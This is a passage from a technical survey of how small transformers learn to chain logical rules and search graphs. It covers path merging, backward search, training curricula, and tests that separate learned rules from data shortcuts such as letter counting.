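Saparov and colleagues think the model stores, at each node's position, a set of nodes reachable from that node. Suppose the links are A>B, B>C and C>D, and the positions of A, B and C each start by adding the next node. A's position can then copy the set {B, C} from B's position and hold {A, B, C}. As the sets grow, each layer can join two of the largest ones, which at best doubles the distance covered, as in the previous section. The model could equally well store the nodes that lead to each node.

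To test the idea, the researchers reconstructed the computation on 2,000 graphs. They set one attention weight at a time to zero or to a large value, and kept the weights for which this noticeably affected the answer. For each of these, they replaced node labels or removed positional information in the input to find out what it depended on. They counted a graph as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried information to the final output about every node on the path.

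Path merging explained how the trained models handled almost all the graphs tested, but it did not do so for a model with random weights. However, the merges were often smaller than they could have been. The model had more layers than it needed, so training did not require it to double its reach with every merge. This could also explain why a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could complete searches of 13 and 14 steps but none longer.

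Saparov and colleagues' analysis discarded attention links that were neither merges nor copies from nodes reachable from the start or the goal, so, as they acknowledge, it could miss a second mechanism. It also does not settle how Brinkmann and colleagues' model merges paths, since that model has a causal mask and has to gather information at registers and the last position. In both studies, the models learned to run searches in parallel and join their results.

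Merging can in principle more than double the distance covered with each layer. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a simplified transformer that decides which nodes are connected in a graph whose links have no direction. They proved that L layers can handle distances of up to 3^L links, and that no choice of nonnegative weights does better on every graph. If two positions each store every node within r links, an attention head can match them whenever their sets overlap, which is possible up to a distance of 2r. The values it copies from the matched position add another r links, for a total of 3r. Trained models with two and three layers were reliable up to 9 and 27 links, as predicted.

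This tripling would not be safe with rules. If A implies C and B implies C, then A and B share a consequence, but neither implies the other. A model that merges rules has to check that one partial path ends where the next begins.

Ye and colleagues also found a fallback comparable to one-step look-ahead. When too many training graphs contained distances longer than the model could handle, it learned to treat two nodes as connected if both had many links. When they restricted training to distances it could handle, it learned the proper algorithm. The same could be tried with trees by training only on paths of up to five links. If look-ahead is just a response to paths that are too long for the deduction heads, it should disappear.

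A model's chance of learning path merging falls quickly as graphs grow. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and for the larger graphs hardly any learned the task. Making the models bigger did not reliably help. They also let models write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then returns to the last fork. Models with three layers could learn this, but training still became harder as graphs grew. All the models were small, so the experiments are weak evidence about what much larger ones could learn.

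### Backward search in other models

Models trained on other graphs also seem to search from the goal. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used star graphs, which have several branches of equal length starting from a central node, with the goal at the end of one. The model must name the first node on that branch. A small transformer trained on one branch length at a time solved most graphs with three nodes per branch but failed with four. Its attention was spread evenly over the branches when it failed, but concentrated on the path between the goal and the center when it succeeded with three or more branches. With two branches, its attention was not concentrated this way even when it succeeded, perhaps because it followed one branch forwards and chose the other if the goal was not there.

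Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned large language models and tested them on longer branches than they had trained on. In 95 percent of its errors, Qwen2.5-7B gave a node on the correct branch that was too far from the center. A search that started at the goal and stopped too early would produce this error. The attention patterns and the errors are both consistent with a backward search, but Xu and colleagues did not patch the models to confirm its direction.

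*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports backward search in two-layer models trained to predict two tokens at once. When such a model had to name the middle node of a path, its first layer attended to the goal and its second layer retrieved the node before the goal. The same kind of model trained to predict one token at a time showed no such pattern and failed at the task. An eight-layer model trained to predict several tokens at once had similar attention patterns on larger star graphs.

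*Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a transformer that finds shortest paths by comparing distances between learned embeddings rather than by climbing layer by layer.

A model that can write down its search needs far fewer layers. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a one-layer transformer writes the path from the goal up to the root and then writes it again in reverse. One attention head finds the next node, and the other detects the root and switches direction. One layer is enough partly because the input already combines each parent and child in one vector, so the model can skip the copying that the first layer does in Brinkmann and colleagues' model. Ma and Sojoudi proved that two layers can search forwards through any directed graph, including one with cycles, if the model can write down wrong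 turns and go back. Brinkmann and colleagues' model cannot do this, because the first node it writes must already be on the right path.

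## What training must supply for chaining to emerge

A transformer can have enough layers to follow a chain of rules and still never learn to do it. Whether it learns depends on the training data and on which parts of the answer training rewards. By inspecting their two-layer logic model at several points in training, Maltoni and Ferrara showed the order in which the parts of its circuit appeared.

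### Stages in the logic model

They counted an answer as correct only if every character was right. In the run they examined most closely, accuracy rose in steps:

| Epoch | Fully correct answers | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 20% | complete and link the first rules of a chain |
| 50 | about 60% | write the whole chain, but almost guess the verdict |
| 65 | nearly all | write the chain and give the right verdict |

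An epoch is one pass through the 3,072 training puzzles. Other runs had similar plateaus, at 20 to 30 percent and at 60 to 80 percent.

At epoch 30, induction heads for rule completion and rule chaining already existed but worked well only near the start of the chain. Maltoni and Ferrara guess that the model had not yet fully learned to use positions. They also point out that most training puzzles have only one or a few correct rules at the start. Their generator breaks each negative puzzle's chain at a random point, so the first place in the written answer should hold a real rule in 90 percent of these puzzles, the third in 50 percent and the fifth in 10 percent. Places without a rule hold underscores. In positive puzzles, the first place always holds a real rule, but the fifth does so only when the chain uses all five rules. The model therefore gets much more practice with the first place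 than with the fifth.

By epoch 50, the model got every chain right but the verdict right only 54.7 percent of the time, because the attention links that locate the goal among the written rules had not formed yet.

The model learned the verdict last, though it could have learned to judge a finished chain before it could write one, because during training it predicts each character from the correct preceding text. The verdict's small share of the loss may explain the delay. Guessing among twenty letters gives a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0, for each of the ten letters in a full chain, while guessing the verdict gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7, once. The verdict therefore accounts for only about 2 percent of the loss that training can remove. Giving the verdict more weight in the loss would test this explanation.

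Counting only perfect answers also makes gradual progress look sudden. If a model gets each of ten letters right with probability p, independently of the others, it writes the whole chain correctly with probability p¹⁰. This is 11 percent for p = 0.8, 35 percent for p = 0.9 and 90 percent for p = 0.99. (Real errors are not independent, since one wrong letter usually sends the rest of the chain astray.)

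The plateaus need a different explanation. Half of the negative puzzles have chains of at most two rules, so a model that could write only these chains and guessed the verdict would solve about 25 percent of the negative puzzles, which is close to the first plateau. Multiplying many small improvements cannot explain the last rise either. Once all the chains are right, the share of perfect answers equals the accuracy of the verdict, so the model must have learned this one character quickly.

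About 80 percent of runs succeeded within 250 epochs when the model had six layers, eight heads per layer and MLPs, compared with 20 percent for the two-layer model. The puzzle can be solved without the extra components, but they evidently make a solution easier to find.

### The same path in two directions

Maltoni and Ferrara also trained a two-layer model without MLPs on the tree puzzles from the previous section. It reached 54 percent accuracy on new trees after 50 epochs when it had to write the path from the root to the goal, but 99.7 percent after two epochs when it had to write the same path from the goal to the root.

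Both versions use the same trees, and their answers contain the same nodes and the same number of written steps, but in a different order. In the earlier example, the path from the root is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9. A model that starts at the goal needs only one lookup per step, which two layers can do. Maltoni and Ferrara found similar induction-head circuits for rule completion. A model that starts at the root must follow three links up from the goal before it can write 8.

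Written steps therefore extend what a shallow model can do only if its few layers can compute each step from the prompt and the text so far. The 54 percent probably comes largely from trees that require few real choices, such as those with nearly all their nodes on one path.

### A proof for one layer

A shallow model can still output the path from root to goal if it first writes the path from goal to root. Yang and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can learn to do this through gradient descent.

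In their simpler task, the model only writes the path from the goal to the root. Each link takes up one input column, which contains the embedding of the parent above the embedding of the child:

(e(parent), e(child))

The attention head compares the current node u with the child v in every column. Training changes a single matrix B, and the score is

e(v)ᵀ B e(u)

Gradient descent makes this score grow when u and v are the same node and keeps it small otherwise. The softmax then concentrates on the link whose child is the current node, and the head copies the entire column, including the parent. For example, when the current node is 9, the head finds the column (5, 9) and copies it. Node 5 then becomes the current node, and the next match is (2, 5).

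One layer is enough because Yang and colleagues put both ends of a link in each column when they build the input. The model therefore needs no first layer for copying, and the result does not contradict the lower bound for one-layer models on the induction task.

For the path from the root, the model has two heads and a stage label in every column. The first head finds the next link and swaps its two nodes, while the second decides which label to write. On the example tree, the solution writes eight columns:

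| Step | Nodes written | Stage | Where the first head finds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 5 | backward | the link 5>9 |
| 2 | 5, 2 | backward | the link 2>5 |
| 3 | 2, 8 | backward | the link 8>2 |
| 4 | 8, 4 | backward | the link 4>8 |
| 5 | 4, 8 | forward | step 4 |
| 6 | 8, 2 | forward | step 3 |
| 7 | 2, 5 | forward | step 2 |
| 8 | 5, 9 | forward | step 1 |

After step 4, the current node is 4, which matches a special column that marks the root, so the second head changes the label from backward to forward. The label also affects the first head, which attends more to links from the prompt in the backward stage and more to columns the model wrote on the way up in the forward stage. As a result, there is never a choice between two children in the forward stage.

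The proof assumes that the embeddings are orthogonal and of equal length, that all trained weights start at zero, and that every training tree is a perfect binary tree of the same depth. Yang and colleagues fix the value and output matrices and train only the matrices that compare queries with keys. Gradient descent minimizes the average loss over all possible trees. The number of updates needed to bring this loss below ε grows at most roughly as 1/ε for the backward task and 1/ε^(3/2) for the two-stage task.

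The trained model also works on unseen trees of other shapes, as long as their nodes come from the same set. In experiments with random samples of trees instead of the full average, the error approached zero on 1,024 test trees whose nodes had up to three children.

This is good evidence that gradient descent can find a general rule for climbing trees. But the training answers contain the whole backward path, and even the label that marks the turn, so this isn't evidence that a model would learn to climb first without such examples.

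### Written steps as a curriculum

The six-layer model that writes paths from the root gets no such help, yet it learns the task. Models of the same size that only had to answer yes or no did not learn to deduce. This is puzzling because choosing the first node of a path requires almost the whole search, much as answering yes or no does.

Maltoni and Ferrara propose that written paths act as a curriculum, in which the model learns easy problems first and builds on them. Every path contains problems of several difficulties:

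| Already written | Next node | Links to climb from 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 2, 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 |

A model that has learned only to copy the goal already gets the last node right. Each added lookup lets it get one more node right, moving backward from the goal. A layer can therefore become useful as soon as the layers before it work. In the three-parameter model of two-rule chains, by contrast, no layer helped much until the others worked.

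The learning curves fit this proposal. After the first epoch, the model predicted nodes near the goal much better than distant ones, and the difference shrank with further training. It also solved short paths first. After the second epoch, paths of medium length were the hardest, probably because their trees are more balanced and contain more real choices. By the tenth epoch, the model solved complex examples reliably.

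Models usually learn easy problems first, even when these contribute nothing to harder ones, so the curves do not show that the easy predictions caused the hard ones to succeed. Written paths also carry more information than yes-or-no answers. Each node is one of sixteen, so it can carry up to four bits, while a yes-or-no answer carries at most one.

To establish the cause, one could train two copies of the six-layer model on long paths only. The loss would include every node for the first copy, but only the node after the root for the second. The second copy would train on more trees so that both made the same number of graded predictions. If only the first copy learned to choose the node after the root, the easier predictions along the path would be necessary. Adding short paths to the second copy's data would then show whether they can replace the missing predictions.

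Saparov and colleagues' results suggest that models can learn to search when trained only to name the next node, though the training data in that study contained searches of all lengths in equal numbers. A mixture of lengths is not always enough. Maltoni and Ferrara's model memorized its yes-or-no puzzles, even though they had chains of one to five rules.

### Easy questions first, or mixed in

Yao and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment, though on a different task. Their questions have the form "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", and the model must answer immediately from memorized facts. They compared training only on questions with the target number of steps, training on a mix of these and easier questions from the start, and training on the easier questions first. The last two methods used the same easier questions, and the number of training steps was the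 same.

The table gives the smallest tested number of target questions that brought accuracy above 80 percent. The small version has 250 people and 10 relations, and the large one has 500 people and 20 relations.

| Task | Target questions only | Easier ones mixed in | Easier ones first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps, small | 20,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Four steps, small | 80,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
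| Three steps, large | 200,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Four steps, large | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

The last row shows the effect of order most clearly. Both methods used 100,000 four-step questions and 132,000 easier ones. The model reached 100 percent accuracy when the easier questions came first and 3.7 percent when they were mixed in. So, at least on this task, including easier questions is not enough for high accuracy.

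Yao and colleagues then used activation patching at many points in training to see when the model began to rely on each intermediate person. In a model trained only on four-step questions, the layers for the first three people became important at about the same time, after about 17,000 training steps. In a model that started with easier questions, they became important one after another, each building on those already in place. This is what the curriculum explanation predicts, although the two models were also trained on different amounts of data.

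The advantage of starting with easier questions is consistent with Wang and colleagues' theorem that mixing in short examples also avoids an exponential amount of training. A polynomial amount can still be much more than training in stages requires. The theorem also assumes a simplified transformer and training examples whose lengths double, as the distance covered does from layer to layer in the construction.

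### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning can lead a model to write out steps without being shown which ones to write. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied this with two separate chains of equal length. The prompt contains the links of both chains and a starting node, and the model writes nodes until it reaches the end of either chain. It receives a reward only if it ends on the starting node's chain.

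Several strategies can get nearly the full reward, including wandering back and forth along the right chain for a long time before reaching its end. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training still leads a one-layer transformer to follow the chain directly, one node at a time, if enough training examples start near the end. The learned strategy then works from any starting point, including at distances from the end that the model did not see in training. If too few examples start near the end, the model's behavior hardly changes even after exponentially long training.

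Short examples matter because the model has to succeed by chance before it can learn from success. If it gets each step right 60 percent of the time, it gets a whole ten-step chain right only 0.6 percent of the time. On long chains, the reward is therefore a poor indicator of whether any particular step was right.

As in Yang and colleagues' proof, one layer is enough because each link is a single token that already combines its two nodes. The theorem also uses linear attention, which is simpler than softmax attention. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that the main effects persisted when they relaxed most of their assumptions, and that experiments with Qwen models on mathematical problems were consistent with the theory.

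Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, calculated how much a curriculum can reduce the number of attempts needed when a pretrained model begins by choosing evenly among the possible steps. Suppose there are ten options at each of five steps. Finding the whole sequence by chance takes about 100,000 (10⁵) attempts. If the model first learns the first step, then the first two, and so on, each stage takes about ten attempts, or fifty in total. Giving the model most of the solution at first and gradually removing these hints has a similar effect. Bu and colleagues proved that both methods reduce the number of attempts from exponential to polynomial in their setting, which requires the difficulty to rise moderately at each stage.

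A curriculum needs a source of easier problems. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) studies models that generate their own by splitting a long problem into much shorter ones. The models learn to solve the shorter problems and then combine the solutions.

### Practice in every role

Training also has to show the model facts in the roles they will play later. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained an eight-layer GPT-2 model on 40,000 made-up facts and on questions that combine two of them without written steps. They included 2,000 facts on their own but kept them out of the two-step training questions.

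The model first memorized its training examples. It then began to answer new combinations of facts it had practiced in two-step questions. Later, it could use a withheld fact as the first step, but it never learned to use one as the second step.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues kept certain facts as first steps in the training questions but removed them as second steps. The model then failed on new questions that needed these facts as the second step, while its performance on other questions was unaffected. The model could combine practiced facts without having seen them on their own, though seeing them that way made learning faster.

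The causal mask explains the difference between the two steps. Because it blocks access to later tokens, the model's internal state after reading a person and the first relation is the same for a single fact and for a two-step question. Practice with single facts therefore helps with the first step, but the second step has no such shared state. Even with withheld first steps, the model succeeded when 20 percent of the facts were withheld, but not when 50 or 70 percent were.

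To locate the intermediate result, Ye and colleagues copied the state at the first relation from one question into another. When they did this in the middle layers of a model that could answer new questions, the model often applied the second question's final relation to the first question's intermediate result. Earlier in training, before the model could answer new questions, copying the state almost never had this effect, even though the logit lens already recovered the intermediate result 92.1 percent of the time for practiced facts. A result can therefore be readable from the residual stream long before later layers can use it.

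In the meantime, the model came to represent each intermediate result more consistently. Its states for the same result became more similar across questions, and accuracy rose with this similarity. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on practiced facts did not closely follow similarity, so consistent representations seem to be necessary but not sufficient.

Implication puzzles should not require training on each fact as a second step, because the rules are in the prompt and a later layer can look up any of them by matching letters. But training still has to cover the lookup at each position in the chain, and at epoch 30 the logic model could do it reliably only for the first few positions.

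## Telling a learned rule from a shortcut

Maltoni and Ferrara also trained models on final answers without written chains. None of these models learned to deduce, though some looked successful. They had memorized the training puzzles or picked up a regularity in how a program generated them.

### Memorized answers

Memorization was the easiest shortcut to detect. A model with six layers, eight heads per layer and MLPs had to answer implication puzzles with a single 0 or 1. Even with 150,000 training puzzles, it got nearly all of those right but did little better than chance on new ones. Six layers should be enough to follow five rules, so depth was probably not the obstacle. The model also had enough capacity to memorize the answers, which amount to at most 150,000 bits, since a network of this size has about 1.2 million parameters.

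New puzzles expose memorization, but not a regularity that the generator puts into every puzzle.

### Counting letters

In an earlier version of the implication generator, every positive puzzle used all five rules, and only negative puzzles contained an extra letter that broke the chain. Maltoni and Ferrara trained a model with two layers, two heads per layer and MLPs on 36,864 such puzzles, again with answers only. To their surprise, it learned the task, but they found no induction heads. Further tests showed that the model was counting the distinct letters in the prompt.

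These two prompts show why that worked:

C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F, D>E. Does A>F follow?

C>K, A>B, B>C, E>F, D>E. Does A>F follow?

The first prompt contains six letters, A to F, and the answer is yes. The second also contains a seventh letter, K, and the answer is no. Replacing D with K breaks the chain but leaves D in the prompt, because D still begins D>E. The same happens wherever the chain breaks, since every letter in a full chain occurs exactly twice, counting the question.

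To separate counting from deduction, one needs puzzles on which they disagree. With the first list of rules, asking whether F>A follows is enough. There are still six letters, so a model that counts would answer yes, but the right answer is no. The reverse case is a positive puzzle with seven letters:

K>F, C>D, B>C, A>B, D>E. Does A>E follow?

Four rules lead from A to E, so the answer is yes, while a model that counts would answer no.

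The current generator produces puzzles like the last one because its positive chains vary in length and the unused rules add other letters. A small part of the correlation remains, because a full chain of five rules still has only six letters, while every negative puzzle has seven. If a fifth of the positive puzzles had full chains, counting letters would give the right answer 60 percent of the time. If a model writes out the chain, counting letters could help it only with the final digit.

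### Node numbers in the trees

On the tree puzzles, a full-size model trained on answers alone reached 80 to 90 percent accuracy after 50 epochs. Maltoni and Ferrara found this suspicious because the tree task is in effect a more general version of the implication task, which such a model could only memorize. They found the cause in the published generator, which first builds the path from the root to the goal out of randomly chosen nodes. It then attaches the remaining nodes at random places, in ascending order of their numbers, so a parent that is not on the path always has a smaller number than its child.

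Any link from a larger number to a smaller one must therefore start on the path. In the earlier example, the path was 4, 8, 2, 5, 9, and the tree also contained the link 13>10. Under the old generator, that link would have proved that 13 was on the path. The example comes from an unbiased tree, where the link doesn't show whether 13 is on the path.

Without the bias, the answer-only model reached only about 50 to 60 percent in the same number of epochs. The drop shows that it had depended on the node numbers, but not exactly how it used them. The model that wrote out its paths did not need the bias.

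### Correlations that come from logic

A better program can remove biases like these, but Zhang and colleagues pointed out that some correlations come from logic itself. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable, but it never makes a provable one unprovable. So, all else being equal, problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer yes. Among the problems the researchers made by generating the rules first, the answer was yes for 49.9 percent of those with 38 rules and 92.7 percent of those with 80.

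To remove this cue, they discarded problems until yes and no were about equally common for each number of rules up to 80. The BERT model trained on the original data scored 88.3 percent on the balanced six-step problems, down from 95.5 percent on the original ones, so it had evidently used the number of rules. Training on the balanced data raised the score on the other generator's six-step problems from 57.3 to 68.1 percent. That is still poor, so the number of rules was probably not the only cue.

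Balancing several cues at once quickly becomes expensive. Suppose that a share p of the problems with some feature have the answer yes, where p is more than half. To keep the same number of problems with that feature and still have as many negative as positive ones, one has to generate

k = 0.5 / (1 − p)

times as many problems. Zhang and colleagues calculated this for one combination of features:

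| Features of the problem | Answer is yes | Problems to generate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| Also an average rule length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times as many |
| Also 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times as many |

Rule length matters because a rule with many premises applies only if all of them hold. Other combinations of features can be even more one-sided, and nobody can list every feature that might matter. Newer datasets still rely on specific precautions, which work only against cues their designers have thought of. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), for example, uses fresh random strings as names and corrupts a randomly chosen axiom of a proof.

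One can construct pairs of problems that look nearly the same but have opposite answers, instead of discarding problems. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, did this with problems like those of Zhang and colleagues. To make a provable statement unprovable, they removed rules or facts and added others that kept the problem about as complex. To make an unprovable statement provable, they added one rule that completed a proof and removed another with the same conclusion. This reduced the answer's correlation with the number of rules from 0.277 to 0.019, and its correlation with the number of times the queried statement occurs from 0.431 to 0.078. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that more complex correlations remain.

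The effect of the pairs depended on whether the models also trained on written steps. In eight-layer models trained on both written steps and direct answers, the pairs raised direct-answer accuracy on the second type of problem by about 7 percentage points. In models trained only on direct answers, the change was −0.6 points, with an uncertainty of 7.8. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that can reduce its loss only through shortcuts has nothing left to learn from once the shortcuts are gone. This might also explain why Maltoni and Ferrara's answer-only models failed after the repairs to the generators.

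Vompa and Tammet trained models on data that included written reasoning steps. When they increased the number of layers from 8 to 128, direct answers became as accurate as written reasoning on problems of up to six steps, the longest in training. Written reasoning was still more accurate on deeper problems.

The implication puzzles avoid the cues that Zhang and colleagues found, since they always have five rules with one premise each. Single-premise rules also make it possible to balance a puzzle completely. For example, a puzzle can shuffle together the rules of two separate chains of equal length, one from A to F and one from G to L. A>F follows and A>L does not, but the rules are the same for both questions, and each letter has a counterpart in the other chain. A model can do better than chance only by connecting A to the end of its chain. This balance is harder to arrange when rules have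 several premises and statements can have several proofs.

### Shortcuts in written steps

A model that writes out its steps can still use a shortcut. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) tested this by planting cues that predicted the answer during training. In some problems, a value from deep inside the computation always equaled the final answer, so the model could copy it from its own written steps. In others, the answer depended on whether the final token fell at an even or an odd position. The chain-of-thought models were almost perfect while the cue held. When the cue no longer predicted the answer, they made many errors, and these errors followed the cue. A second kind of model, which could not see the cue at the step it was working on, was much more stable.

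A correct written chain is therefore not enough to show that a model follows rules. We also need to check whether anything else in the data could have produced it.

### Evidence for a learned rule

Maltoni and Ferrara conclude that their two-layer chain-of-thought model learned the underlying rules of inference and is not a statistical learner. The small training set supports this conclusion. The model saw only 3,072 puzzles, while twenty letters can form about 27.9 million sequences of six different letters. It also could not learn which letters usually go together, because there are 380 possible rules with two different letters, and a particular rule such as A>B appears in only about one puzzle in 76. After "A>", a guess from letter frequencies would be right about one time in 19. The model still writes the right letter in new puzzles, and researchers can trace the look-up that finds it.

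A letter count is also not enough to write the chain. It might predict the yes-or-no verdict, but it doesn't show that B follows A. In the earlier experiment with the biased generator, the answer-only model counted letters, while the chain-of-thought model behaved much like the current one. The chain-of-thought model may have used the count for its verdict, but it still had to learn the look-up to write the chain.

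All this evidence comes from puzzles in one format. The rules are always in the same five places, no letter begins more than one rule, chains have at most five rules, and every letter appeared in training. Maltoni and Ferrara do not report tests of the two-layer model outside these limits. Four kinds of test would be informative:

| Change | A model that follows the rules | A model that relies on a shortcut |
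|---|---|---|
| Letters not seen in training | Finds and copies them like any others | Fails if it relies on particular letters |
| Longer chains | Continues to the end of the chain | Stops early or guesses |
| Altered syntax | Succeeds if it can still identify heads and tails | Fails if it relies on fixed places |
| Irrelevant or branching rules | Ignores rules that do not help | Fails if it relies on counts or on having only one way to continue |

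Other researchers have run versions of these tests on related models, and the results are often harder to interpret than the table suggests.

### Unseen letters

In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained ten-layer transformers on Horn-rule problems with the forward chaining written out. They kept 100 tokens out of training and later used them as the names of statements. Standard models did well with familiar names but failed when even one name was new, either leaving it out of the written steps or replacing it with a familiar one.

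Part of the problem is that training teaches a model never to write these tokens. In addition, the vectors of the unseen tokens become almost identical. For two tokens i and j that never occur as outputs, Lazić and colleagues proved that one step of gradient descent changes the distance between their output vectors as follows:

new distance ≤ (1 − ηλ + η r² p) × old distance

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay (which pulls all weights towards zero), r is the maximum length of the vectors in the last layer, and p is the highest probability that the model still gives to either token. As the model learns that the tokens never occur, p approaches zero. The factor then falls below 1, and the vectors move closer together. In models that use the same vectors for input and output, the tokens also become hard to tell apart as inputs.

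Freezing the vectors at their random starting values prevented this, and the models could then reason with unseen names. The rest of the network could evidently learn a procedure that works for any name. The same problem occurs in larger models. In the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the vectors of 99 unused tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. When fine-tuned on logic problems, this model needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90 percent accuracy with unused tokens as names, but fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives.

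Maltoni and Ferrara's two-layer model also uses the same vectors for input and output, so it would probably fail on a twenty-first letter for the same reason.

A fairer test would use familiar letters in new combinations, for instance by leaving A>B out of training and then including it in a test puzzle. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) does this with pairs of operations on binary numbers. Accuracy on the pairs used in training was always between 88 and 94 percent, but in four examples accuracy on the withheld pair ranged from 28.2 to 73.2 percent. The hardest of the four began with an operation that discards a digit, so different inputs gave the same result. In that example, rough representations of the operations were good enough for the training pairs but not for the withheld one. Similar accuracy on familiar combinations can therefore hide large differences in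 what models have learned.

### Longer chains

The two-layer model cannot process a prompt with six rules, because it has no trained vectors for the additional positions. One could instead train it on chains of up to three rules and test it on chains of four and five. Ran-Milo and colleagues ran a similar test using chains of equal length. They trained their model on starting points at most four steps from the end, and it also succeeded from starting points up to eleven steps away.

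The two-layer model might do worse on such a test. In training, the last two positions of its written answer would always be underscores, so it could learn to put them there regardless of the prompt.

Even success on longer chains can come from a shortcut. In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a 67-million-parameter transformer to answer questions such as "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3?" The training chains had three to six nodes, and the training answers were only yes or no. A model trained only on chains in their natural order could handle longer ones, but it did not generalize to branches or to chains in which some links pointed the other way. A model can get the right answer for an ordered chain of any length by checking which name comes first in the text, and this shortcut would explain both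 results.

Models trained on a mixture that included reversed links did better. On graphs with five nodes and 1.4 links per node, the best of them reached 88 percent, compared with 72 percent for the model trained on ordered chains. But with twelve nodes, none got above 71 percent.

### Altered syntax

If the format never changes in training, a model may learn to rely on it. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied this with sequences in which a trigger token occurs twice and the model has to repeat the token that followed it the first time. The training sequences had ℓ irrelevant tokens before the first trigger and another ℓ between the answer and the second trigger. The second trigger is then at position T = 2ℓ + 3, and the answer is always at position (T + 1)/2. A model can find the answer by matching the trigger, as an induction head does, or by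 attending to the middle of the sequence.

Kawata and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on how much ℓ varies. If q_ℓ is the probability of ℓ, they measure the lack of variety by

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

With a single value of ℓ, R is 1. With ten equally likely values from 10 to 19, it is about 0.14. If R is low enough, the model learns to match the trigger, and this also works for spacings it has not seen. If R is too high, the model fails on some of them. The threshold falls in proportion to the number of possible triggers, so a larger set of symbols requires more variety. (The proof is for a simplified one-layer model whose input already includes the previous token.)

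In the implication puzzles, the order of the rules varies, so the two-layer model has to match letters. But rule heads are always at characters 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 and tails at 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19, so the model may tell heads from tails by these positions instead of by the commas.

A small change would test this. With only four rules, there is room to move them all two places to the right:

,C>D,A>B,B>C,D>E,

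The extra commas move every head to where a tail used to be. A model that recognizes heads by their position should then have trouble finding the next rule, while one that uses the commas and arrows should not. Extra commas might cause errors by themselves, so a control would use them to move the rules four places, which puts heads back in familiar positions.

Urrutia and colleagues distinguish attention heads in a similar way. They call a head symbolic if its attention follows tokens when they are moved, and positional if its attention stays on the same positions. Their analysis predicts that symbolic look-up will work on longer inputs than positional look-up, and tests of pretrained models supported this. Symbolic look-up might also handle other changes of format better, but these experiments did not test that.

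A more radical change would be to write A>B as B<A. The two-layer model was never trained on the symbol <, so failure would show only that it has not learned the notation.

### Irrelevant and branching rules

The two-layer model already deals with irrelevant rules to some extent. In the broken puzzle with C>K, the rules D>E and E>F form a separate chain that the model has to leave out of its answer. A slightly harder test would add a rule that joins the chain from outside:

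A>B, K>B, B>C, C>D, D>E. Does A>E follow?

In the training puzzles, no letter ends more than one rule, but here B ends two. If the account of the circuit is right, this should not matter, because the model finds the rule that begins with A and then the one that begins with B.

Rules that branch forwards, such as A>B and A>G in the same list, test search as well as rule-following. The written format doesn't let a model try one branch and then return to the other, so a model could apply single rules perfectly and still choose the wrong branch. The transformers in the studies of trees and graphs described earlier can handle branches, but they trained on branching data.

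### What counts as having a rule

The two-layer model may work only in the format it was trained on. If so, people can reasonably disagree about whether it has learned a rule.

The best argument that the two-layer model has learned a rule is that formal logic is itself a matter of matching symbols. Modus ponens applies to expressions because of their form, whatever they stand for. A program that checks proofs follows rules, even though it may reject a text because of a missing bracket. The two-layer model is as general as modus ponens requires, since it uses the same look-up for all twenty letters and for rules anywhere in the list. Failures outside the format may not be failures of inference, as the experiments with frozen vectors show for unseen names. A model can also follow rules by more than one procedure. In Vompa and Tammet's models, answers became readable in fewer layers when rules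 had one premise than when they had three, which suggests that the models joined simple rules together but applied complex ones step by step.

The best argument against calling the look-up a learned rule is that a rule of inference does not depend on where it appears or how many times it has already been used. A proof checker has a strict format too, but its grammar allows expressions of any length. The two-layer model has five places, and early in training its look-up worked well only for the first few. It may have learned several similar look-ups, one for each place, instead of a single rule. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) sets a stricter standard, which requires deduction to work even for rules that are completely new to the system, not just on one distribution of problems.

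The model meets part of that standard, because every puzzle gives it a new set of rules. It also writes its chain by looking up the rules in the prompt, whereas the models that counted letters or compared node numbers reached an answer without following them. The two-layer model therefore seems to have learned a rule, but one that may hold only for this format. Retraining it with a varying number of commas between the rules would show how much of the restriction comes from the data. If the new model formed the same circuit and solved puzzles with unfamiliar spacing, the fixed positions would no longer be an objection, though the limit of five rules still would be.

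## Deductive circuits in pretrained language models

The two-layer model learned one task in one format. Models trained on ordinary text can also solve short logic problems, and several teams have looked for the attention heads responsible. Most found heads that seem to look up rules or facts by matching symbols. Few tested whether these are induction heads, so that is less clear.

### Four families of heads

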